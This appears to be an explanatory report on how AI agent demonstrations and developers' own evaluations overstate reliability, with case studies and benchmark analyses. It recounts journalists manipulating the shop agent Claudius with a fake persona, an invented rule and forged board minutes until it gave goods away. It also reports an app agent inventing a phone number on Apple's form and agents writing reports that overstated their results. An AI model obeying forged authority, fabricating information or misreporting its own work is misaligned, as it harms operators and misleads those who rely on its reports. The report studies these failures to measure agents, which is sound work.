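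The task was familiar in other ways. Carlini had already given it to earlier Claude models, so he had seen how they failed. The agents had no internet access, but their model had probably been trained on the source code of existing compilers.

Carlini published the compiler's weaknesses along with its successes. The compiler needs GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the demonstration video also used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that produce the final executable file. Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produces slower code than GCC with optimisation off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but could not, which suggests he stopped near the limit of what the agents could do, rather than at a point chosen to make the results look good.

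The source code was public, and the first bug report was titled "Hello world does not compile", referring to the simplest program that beginners write. Kapoor and colleagues describe sharply divided reactions, with enthusiasts seeing months of expert work done in days and critics comparing the result with what a competent compiler engineer would produce.

The most informed outside opinion came from Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the programming language Swift. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Lattner was generally impressed by the code and called it a "competent textbook implementation" at about the level of a strong undergraduate team. That fits Carlini's own description of the code as reasonable but far below expert quality. The demonstration held up because Anthropic claimed about as much as the code supported. However, Lattner assessed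 only the code, and nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the process on a program of their own choosing.

### A shop in Anthropic's office and in a newsroom

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop. The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and used Slack to answer customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and played the part of the wholesaler.

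The shop lost money even in this home environment. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that Claudius had turned down $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and handed out discount codes to anyone who argued for them. Claudius also gave employees 25% off, although nearly all its customers were employees. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius", but blamed many of the mistakes on a lack of suitable tools and instructions.

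Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company supplied those tools. Claudius ran on newer models and got customer records, a web browser and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. Its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

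This improvement has several possible causes, and Anthropic did not test them separately. It thought the required checks were among the most useful changes but doubted that the chief executive, Seymour Cash, helped at all. Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic also acknowledged that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so part of the gain may have come from an easier task.

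Anthropic then invited outsiders to run the shop. In November 2025, Claudius began a three-week run in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom. Andon Labs again supplied the hardware and software, so the main change was the customers. *To Vima* published the account by Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked the machine.

The first version of Claudius followed its rules while only a few people were in the Slack channel. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. After more than 140 messages, one of them persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced a day of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule and got Claudius to set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

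After a week, the newsroom switched to the second version, with a newer model and Seymour Cash in charge. It refused discounts for a while. Then a journalist produced a fake company document and fake board minutes that suspended the chief executive's authority and all profit-making. The two agents discussed the documents, accepted them and made everything free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as the conversation grew too long. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, said the model had fewer safeguards than the ones customers use. He saw the failures as a list of things to fix and the result as enormous progress over earlier models.

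The journalists set out to break the shop and were good at it, so the newsroom result is not a fair estimate of how it would do in an ordinary office. But Anthropic's employees had also tried to break it, and the second version had still become roughly profitable among them. The improvements that worked in Anthropic's office gave little protection against new people with new tricks. Measuring the home advantage would require a human shopkeeper in both places. A person would probably have lost some money to the journalists too, but would be unlikely to have given away the entire stock twice.

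### An app that outsiders got published

In their own demonstration, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the open-source harness OpenClaw, build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They kept the programming easy because they wanted to test how the agent handled the paperwork: certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy and Apple's review forms.

The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app and submit it. Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times. Apple's rules, the team's own approval step and a software crash caused four of these interventions, and the agent caused the fifth by forgetting where it had stored some login details.

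The team reported the preparation, cost and faults as well as the success. They spent about eight hours preparing and did two dry runs that stopped before submission. The agent cost about $1,000 to run, with only $25 spent on building and submitting the app and the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. The app has a sound switch that does nothing. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent made one up, and the team discovered this only when they read its logs. They had told the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it, and they suspect this encouraged it to invent the number.

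This is a single attempt at an easy app, so the agent's success rate could be low. But it is good evidence that the earlier demonstrations of agents completing long projects did not depend entirely on the vendors' staff and settings.

### Work the vendor did not choose

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a more systematic check on claims like Cognition's about Upwork. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as design, video, architecture and data analysis. An agent gets the same client brief and files that the freelancer received. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

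In October 2025, 19 months after Cognition announced that Devin could do real Upwork jobs, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Both this result and Cognition's claim can be true, because a vendor whose agent completes one freelance job in 40 can still find several to show. The index also covers much more than programming, so the jobs chosen for Devin may have been easier than most of the index's projects.

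Agents' success rate has risen 16-fold since then. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of the projects, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With this number of projects, the margin of error is about six points either way, far smaller than the improvement. Vendors' videos from 2025 and 2026 could not have revealed that increase, because an agent can produce an impressive recording at either the old or the new success rate.

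ShellBench, the source of the figures on repeated attempts, tests shorter jobs. The OpenClaw Foundation and its partners based its 100 tasks on patterns in more than 10 million anonymised interactions between people and agents. An AI judge or similar rubric-based grader marks 90 of the tasks. In those 90, the median request is 43 words long and comes with 188 files, such as emails, receipts, spreadsheets and chat logs. Most tasks contain a complication, such as an outdated record, two similar accounts or a fraudulent payment request.

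The three best models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each passed between 61% and 63% of attempts at tasks that an office employee would consider routine.

Part of that failure rate comes from strict grading, since an agent must meet every required criterion to pass. In a task about planning a group dinner, agents picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but met every requirement in only 152. In 331 attempts, the answer's only fault was not naming the files that supported the group's budget or timing. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that omissions accounted for 51% of failures across the benchmark, and that the agent had usually found the missing information. A viewer of a dinner task demonstration would probably check only the restaurant, and by that standard the agents succeeded in 98% of attempts instead of 29%.

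OpenClaw is not neutral either, because it makes one of the five harnesses in the comparison. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) reports that OpenClaw's harness came first with an average of 45.2% and Anthropic's Claude Code came last with 42.9%. If OpenClaw's choice of tasks favoured its product, the visible benefit was at most a couple of points, much less than the effect of the choice of model.

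### Turning a demonstration into a measurement

A genuine demonstration shows that an agent can do something at least once, with the preparation and help it had. Sometimes that is all people need to know. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, because spammers could use agents to submit apps in bulk. A spammer whose agent succeeds 30% of the time needs about three attempts per app and can discard the failures. A company that lets an agent pay its suppliers cannot discard failures so easily, so it needs to know how often they happen.

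To estimate that rate, viewers need information that vendors rarely publish:

- how the vendor found the task, and which others it tried and dropped
- the number of attempts and the result of each one
- when people stepped in, and why
- how many hours of preparation and practice runs came first
- what the attempts cost, and what rule determined when to stop
- the agent's logs and finished work, so that outsiders can check them

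Kapoor and colleagues recommend several of these disclosures. They also ask developers to state exactly which ability they are testing, because people reached opposite conclusions about the compiler depending on whether they saw it as a test of persistence or as a finished product.

Vendors can easily report the number of attempts, and it greatly affects how much a demonstration shows about reliability. If a vendor announces a single attempt beforehand and it succeeds, the result rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%. Ten successes in ten announced attempts rule out rates below 74%. These figures apply only to tasks like the ones in the demonstration, so the vendor should also let someone else choose the tasks. A prospective customer could pick ten jobs from its own backlog on the day.

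Regulators can act when a company has no such evidence. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without ever testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000.

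## Companies' evaluations of their own agents

AI developers test their agents before each major release, and most of the scores buyers see come from these in-house evaluations. An evaluation is more informative than a recorded demonstration because it usually covers a whole benchmark and counts the failures. But the developer still chooses the benchmarks, the settings, and which results to publish.

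### What changes when the developer runs the test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's September 2026 launch post, reports each score as "the maximum at any effort". If the model did best at a medium reasoning setting on one benchmark and at the highest on another, the post reports those scores. This makes the model look slightly better, but it is a reasonable way to elicit its capabilities, because a customer with a hard job can also look for the best setting.

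A developer can also give its agent fast, reliable servers, which help when a task has a time limit. *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) found that lifting the time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2 raised pass rates by about 5 to 10 points. If an outside evaluator's requests wait in a queue, the agent has less time to work, and the evaluator may underestimate it.

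A developer's access makes its tests of dangerous abilities much better. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards that make the released product refuse to write working attacks. Outsiders usually have to test the released product. OpenAI had this problem when it tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on medical questions. When Fable refused to answer, OpenAI used Claude Opus 5 instead, so the published score partly reflects Opus 5's performance.

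OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The second test gives readers good reason to doubt Astra's perfect score, but the drops do not measure home advantage because the newer flaws may simply be harder to exploit.

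A test is less fair when its grader shares the builder's assumptions. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to grade medical answers from both its own models and Claude models. If GPT-5.4 gives higher scores to the style OpenAI trains its models to use, rival models lose points for their style.

Researchers in other fields have compared developers' evaluations with independent ones. In *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) found that studies of school programmes reported substantially larger average effects when the programme's developer had run or commissioned them. In medicine, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis predictor from the software company Epic on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The predictor gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63% of the time, compared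 with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected from guessing. Both the tester and the hospital had changed, so part of the drop may be home advantage in this report's sense.

### Whether published scores reproduce

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon ran 38 AI models in a simple harness with a command line and a few file-editing tools. Each model attempted each of its benchmarks five times. The researchers compared the averages with 66 published scores, most from the model's developer and a few from Datacurve, the company behind the benchmark DeepSWE. They counted a score as reproduced if it fell within the 95% margin of their own result.

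Gupta and colleagues reproduced 44 of the 66 published scores, exceeded 17 and fell short of five by 2.0 to 3.8 points. Some developers had reported scores well below what their models could achieve. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had a published score of 47.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, but Gupta and colleagues got 63.6%.

This is good evidence that developers rarely publish scores that nobody else can obtain, but weaker evidence that any customer could obtain them. Gupta and colleagues adapted the harness to each family of models. For example, they told Claude models to aim for 50 or more tool calls and gave GPT models a format for code changes suited to them. Their margins on Terminal-Bench 2 were about four points either way, so a published score three points too high could still count as reproduced. Amazon also benefits from high scores because it sells access to many of these models and develops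 the toolkit behind the harness.

Any home advantage in the original evaluation also remains when an independent tester reproduces the result. For example, a model that has memorised some of the tasks will still have them memorised in the rerun.

Flaws in the test environment carry over in the same way. Gupta and colleagues removed the leaked repository history from the SWE-Bench Pro environments and reran the models. The table covers the 11 models with a published score and results in both environments.

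| Model | Published score | Rerun, history left in | Rerun, history removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 57.5% | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.0% | 54.6% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 56.8% | 58.6% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.0% | 56.5% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 56.4% | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 44.3% | 57.8% | 43.4% |
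| Qwen3.6 27B | 53.5% | 51.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 49.5% | 46.7% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 51.2% | 47.4% | 47.7% |

If scores within about 1.6 points count as matching, the reruns with the history left in beat five published scores, matched two and fell short of four. With the history removed, they beat one, matched five and fell short of five. Qwen3-Coder Next went from 13.5 points above its published score to 0.9 below, so its apparent improvement came from the leak. Claude Opus 4.6 went from four points above to almost three below. It is unclear which developers removed the history before their own tests, so the last column is a fair check only on those that did.

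A harmless-looking instruction can make such a leak much worse. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to read a file's history before editing it, as a careful engineer might, it scored 66.8%, 17 points higher than with the history removed. To guard against such leaks, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety hid the history from the agent and blocked GitHub in the tests it describes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

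### The revised scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI changed several scores in its Astra post within hours of publishing it on September 3, 2026. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies and found that some changes made Astra look better and Anthropic's models look worse. OpenAI kept editing the post after that article appeared. The table compares the first version, the revised version and a later copy.

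| Score | First version | Revised | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same test | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench with recent flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78.0% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
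| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

OpenAI reversed all the large changes. The remaining changes in the table are gains of 0.2 points for Astra and of 1.5 and 1.9 points for two Anthropic models. The final scores therefore don't support an accusation that OpenAI biased the comparison through these edits. But anyone who read the post on launch day saw a mathematics score for Fable 5.1 that was almost ten points too low, with no notice that it had been changed.

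OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the model version, harness and run, and that its fixes gave the best estimate of the available model's performance. Two of the changes can be traced to reasoning settings. The 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol came from a setting that customers could not buy. An early draft gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 instead of 99.9%, which matches the difference between ARC Prize's results at maximum and high effort.

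Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspect "benchmaxxing", or rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get higher scores. They also object that OpenAI's technical documentation for the hallucination test omits the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an AI data company, considers late changes normal because the model version and test configuration often still change in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to report what they changed in the test whenever they revise a score. OpenAI could have done this in a short note under the table.

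The choice of benchmarks probably affected readers' impression of Astra more than the edits did. In OpenAI's tables, Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol in every row that has a score for both models. In independent tests by Artificial Analysis, according to TNW, Astra did better than its predecessor on long projects and guessed less often when it did not know a fact. It did worse on banking support, scientific programming, reasoning over long documents and a set of economically valuable tasks. On Artificial Analysis's overall index, Astra scored 61.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.9.

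OpenAI included that index in its table, along with the higher scores of three Claude models, so a careful reader could see that Astra's overall gain on an outside measure was small. The regressions on individual tests were harder to find, because a company has little reason to list them. OpenAI also labels eight rows in its tables as internal benchmarks, which outsiders cannot rerun.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

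Even a score that reproduces exactly may not predict how useful an agent is. Coding benchmarks count a patch as correct if it passes their tests, while the owners of a real project also care whether they can read and maintain the code. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI agents' abilities, studied this difference in March 2026 by asking project maintainers to review patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks.

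Four maintainers took part, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it.

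Maintainers sometimes disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches. All of these had been good enough for the real projects, yet the maintainers accepted only about 68%. METR therefore divided every merge rate by 0.68:

adjusted merge rate = merge rate / 0.68

If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted merge rate is 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

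Division makes more sense here than the subtraction used for an adjusted drop. When maintainers rather than tests judged the patches, the success rate fell 32 points for human patches and 35 for AI patches, so subtraction would leave a difference of only three points. But every human patch had passed the tests, compared with about 56% of the AI attempts, and a strict reviewer can reject only patches that reach review. If the AI patches that passed had been as acceptable as the human ones, the maintainers would have merged about 38% of all AI attempts (0.68 × 56%), but they merged about 21%.

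Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem. Newer models improved partly by producing working but poor-quality code where earlier models had failed outright. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, while GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

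METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt, whereas a human developer gets a reviewer's comments and tries again, and better prompts might fix many of the style problems. The study covers three of the benchmark's 12 repositories and one harness, and its newest model is more than a year old.

The review conditions could bias the result in either direction. The maintainers might have recognised human patches that their projects had merged years earlier, which would make the AI patches look worse. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the benchmark's tests. In a small check, this assumption was wrong for one of 27 tasks, but OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many tests that reject correct solutions, so the true gap may be somewhat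 smaller.

METR also found that merge rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. This is only weak evidence that the gap is growing. The difference shrinks to four points a year, with a very wide margin of error, if the analysis includes only models that were the best available when they came out.

An earlier, smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), estimated how much work rejected patches still need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks from two large projects. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and considered none ready to merge. They estimated that the four that had passed the tests would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for the whole task, so an agent can save its user a lot of work even when its patch fails review.

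### A company's test of mergeable code

Cognition, the maker of Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode based on the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's findings as one reason for building it. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 of their own repositories, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also specified what a patch would need before they would merge it.

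Some of these requirements are blockers, and a patch that misses one scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. FrontierCode uses several kinds of check:

- Ordinary tests run the new code. If a correct solution uses different function names, a language model adapts the tests to it.
- The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, which proves that they detect the problem.
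- Limits on scope catch changes to unrelated files.
- A language model judges readability and design against the maintainer's written criteria.

To find weak criteria, each author also tried to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, then checked that a valid solution unlike the reference one would pass. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false passes than on SWE-Bench Pro.

One FrontierCode task asks for a function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, but if someone later changed where warnings go, only the first line would move. The maintainer treats this as a flaw that blocks merging. The patch would have passed ordinary tests, and a reviewer could have had it fixed with a single comment. FrontierCode therefore measures how often an agent satisfies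 a maintainer on its first try, which is stricter than most real reviews.

When FrontierCode came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on its 100 hardest tasks. By September, according to OpenAI's launch post, four models had passed 50% on a revised version, with Claude Fable 5 at 53.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 53.3%. OpenAI had given Astra an extra instruction to follow the project's conventions, avoid unrelated changes and write "clean, mergeable code", which covers several of the things FrontierCode grades. OpenAI says it did not optimise the wording for the test and that Codex already includes a similar instruction. Astra's score is therefore a fair forecast for Codex users, but may be too high for a company that uses the model without that instruction.

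Cognition keeps the tasks private, which protects them from contamination but also prevents outsiders from checking the criteria. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard, so it does not independently confirm them. The page also notes that different models ran in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, and that Cognition gives a score of zero to runs in which the model looked up solutions online.

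Cognition competes in its own benchmark with its coding model SWE-2. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced stricter criteria and larger tasks from more repositories, and compared six models on the old and new versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
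| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |

SWE-2 fell from third place to last. Its adjusted drop is 9.6 points with the other five models as the reference solver. This would fit a home advantage on the older version, which Cognition could study while developing the model. But the three models that had started just below SWE-2 also fell a long way, and the adjusted drop is about five points with only those three as the reference. One model is too little evidence to distinguish a home advantage from a weakness on larger tasks. Cognition published the comparison even though it made its own model look bad, which is some reassurance about how it runs the benchmark.

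### Productivity claims and outside measurements

Companies also report how much faster they work with their own agents. Lopopolo, for example, estimated a tenfold speedup for OpenAI's Codex-written product. Like most such estimates, this one lacks a comparison group.

Outside measurements suggest that the answer depends heavily on what you count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is better evidence than a manager's estimate, but a pull request has no fixed size, and developers ordered to produce more can split one change into two.

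According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. A company could therefore report lines of code or pull requests accurately and still give a very inflated idea of how much more its customers receive. Some of the extra code may still be useful without being released, for example in internal tools.

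Independent studies have their own biases. After an earlier trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down, METR (2026) began a larger one in August 2025 with newer tools. It now considers the data unreliable because more and more developers declined to take part in a study that required them to do some work without AI. If those who benefit most from AI stay away, the study underestimates the benefit. A company can avoid this problem by assigning its own staff to work with or without the tools, but it would have to accept slower work from some of them.

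Who ran the test matters less when anyone can check the result. OpenAI's launch post includes a proof, produced with Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The previous best bound was 240. Mathematicians can check the proof without trusting OpenAI's account of how Astra found it. OpenAI still chose which results to announce, so the proof shows what Astra can achieve but not how often it succeeds.

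In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Like METR's maintainers, these researchers applied a stricter standard than whether the code ran.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results, so a company that relied on its agents' own summaries would have overestimated them. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so familiarity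 may explain part of their improvement.

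## How familiar the human comparison group is

Developers and researchers often describe an agent's ability by comparing it with people, for instance "as good as a software engineer". The meaning of this comparison depends on how well the engineer knows the codebase. A newcomer has to find the right files and learn the project's tools before fixing a bug, while a maintainer may recognise the cause from the bug report. An agent that does better than the newcomer may therefore still do worse than the maintainer.

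### Contractors and maintainers on the same issues

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They timed skilled professionals on most of 170 tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted this formula:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

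Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and h is the agent's horizon. The constant β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve σ equals 50% at zero, so the agent succeeds half the time when t equals h. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the paper, had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

An agent's horizon, h, depends on which people were timed on the tasks. If those people had taken three times as long, every task time t would triple and so would h, even though the agent had solved the same tasks.

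For all but the shortest tasks, the people in the comparison group were contractors with about five years' relevant experience and no background in the particular task. Kwa and colleagues mostly used tasks that need little background, but in 50 recordings they watched, people still spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information.

Kwa and colleagues also tried tasks that need more background, using issues from one of METR's own repositories. The maintainers had fixed these issues during their normal work. Contractors then attempted some of them, and maintainers scored the contractors' fixes. A score of 0.75 or more meant the fix was good enough to merge.

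| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a plotting step that crashes | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1.0 |
| Correct a statistical resampling step | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 0.25 |
| One half of a two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1.0 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues summarise the ratio as 5 to 18. Dividing o3's horizon by those figures gives

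110 / 18 ≈ 6 minutes and 110 / 5 = 22 minutes

An agent that can do tasks that take a contractor nearly two hours may therefore do only tasks that take a maintainer 6 to 22 minutes in a codebase like this one.

The agents' results on these issues fit the contractors' times better. In the paper, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which puts β at roughly 0.8 to 1. Adding the comments took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. The model o1 had a 50% horizon of 39 minutes, so the formula gives it about an 85% chance on a five-minute task and a one-in-three chance on a 93-minute task. Three models, including o1, tried to add the comments about 30 times in total and failed each time. The contractors often did not know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the codebase.

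Four tasks from one repository are too few to establish a general ratio, and other evidence suggests it can be much smaller. In METR's 2025 test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two public projects, the tasks had taken maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. The model, which had a time horizon of about an hour, passed 38% of them (±19 percentage points). The formula would predict a pass rate of about 17% if a newcomer had needed five times as long as the maintainers, and about 44%, which is closer to the actual result, if both were equally fast. Both projects are well documented, and the model may have seen their code in training, so it was perhaps less of a newcomer there than in METR's repository.

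Converting between human times also does not show how much harder a task is for an agent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30 minutes, but rose steadily for longer tasks. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

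### Longer tasks with estimated times

METR has since added harder tasks, including some that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. Long tasks are expensive to time, and METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that their human times are more likely to be estimated rather than measured than those of shorter tasks. Anyone making such an estimate has to assume how well the imagined worker knows the code.

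If the 27 hours are contractor hours, they equal between 1.5 and 5.4 maintainer hours at the ratios from METR's repository. But a newcomer learns a codebase only once, so the ratio should shrink as tasks get longer. In the table above, the three five-minute tasks took contractors 81 minutes on average, and the 20-minute task took 113. A straight line through those figures implies about 70 minutes to get oriented, plus about two contractor minutes for every maintainer minute. On that pattern, 27 contractor hours equal about 12 maintainer hours. Four tasks are too few to show which pattern is right, so the 27 hours could equal anywhere from 1.5 to 12 maintainer hours.

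The comparison group matters much less for the rate of improvement, because a constant ratio multiplies every horizon equally and leaves the doubling time unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction when the error in human times was as large as the typical spread between people. At the current doubling time, switching from contractors to maintainers who are 5 to 18 times faster would lower the horizon by the equivalent of 8 to 15 months of progress. The trend could still be wrong if METR's contractors were more skilled on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

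Some of METR's new tasks compare models with people who know the setting very well. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation. But Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations for METR, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The staff know which evaluations METR needs, and an outside expert might also have failed to design a useful one. If staff also reviewed outsiders' proposals, without knowing who wrote each proposal, the results would show how much of the failure was due to unfamiliarity.

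### Developers in their own repositories

The clearest test of AI among developers who know their code well is now dated, because it used tools from February to June 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their repositories for an average of five years. The repositories averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues to work on and forecast how long they would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

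Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction in time, and outside experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

Earlier experiments had found large benefits from AI. In one that Becker and colleagues cite, developers using AI had a 56% speedup when building a basic web server. Nobody has a home advantage on a new, self-contained program, and the model had probably seen many similar ones. In a mature repository, the developer already knows where to make a change and what reviewers will demand, so the AI has less to add and its work needs more correction.

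The trial cannot show how much of the slowdown was due to the developers' familiarity with the code, because no newcomers attempted the same issues. The developers also knew the code better than the tools, since only 44% had used Cursor before the trial.

In METR's follow-up with newer tools, the ten developers who returned took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Another 47 developers, some from smaller and less mature projects, took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. AI was probably speeding up maintainers by early 2026, but the data don't show how much.

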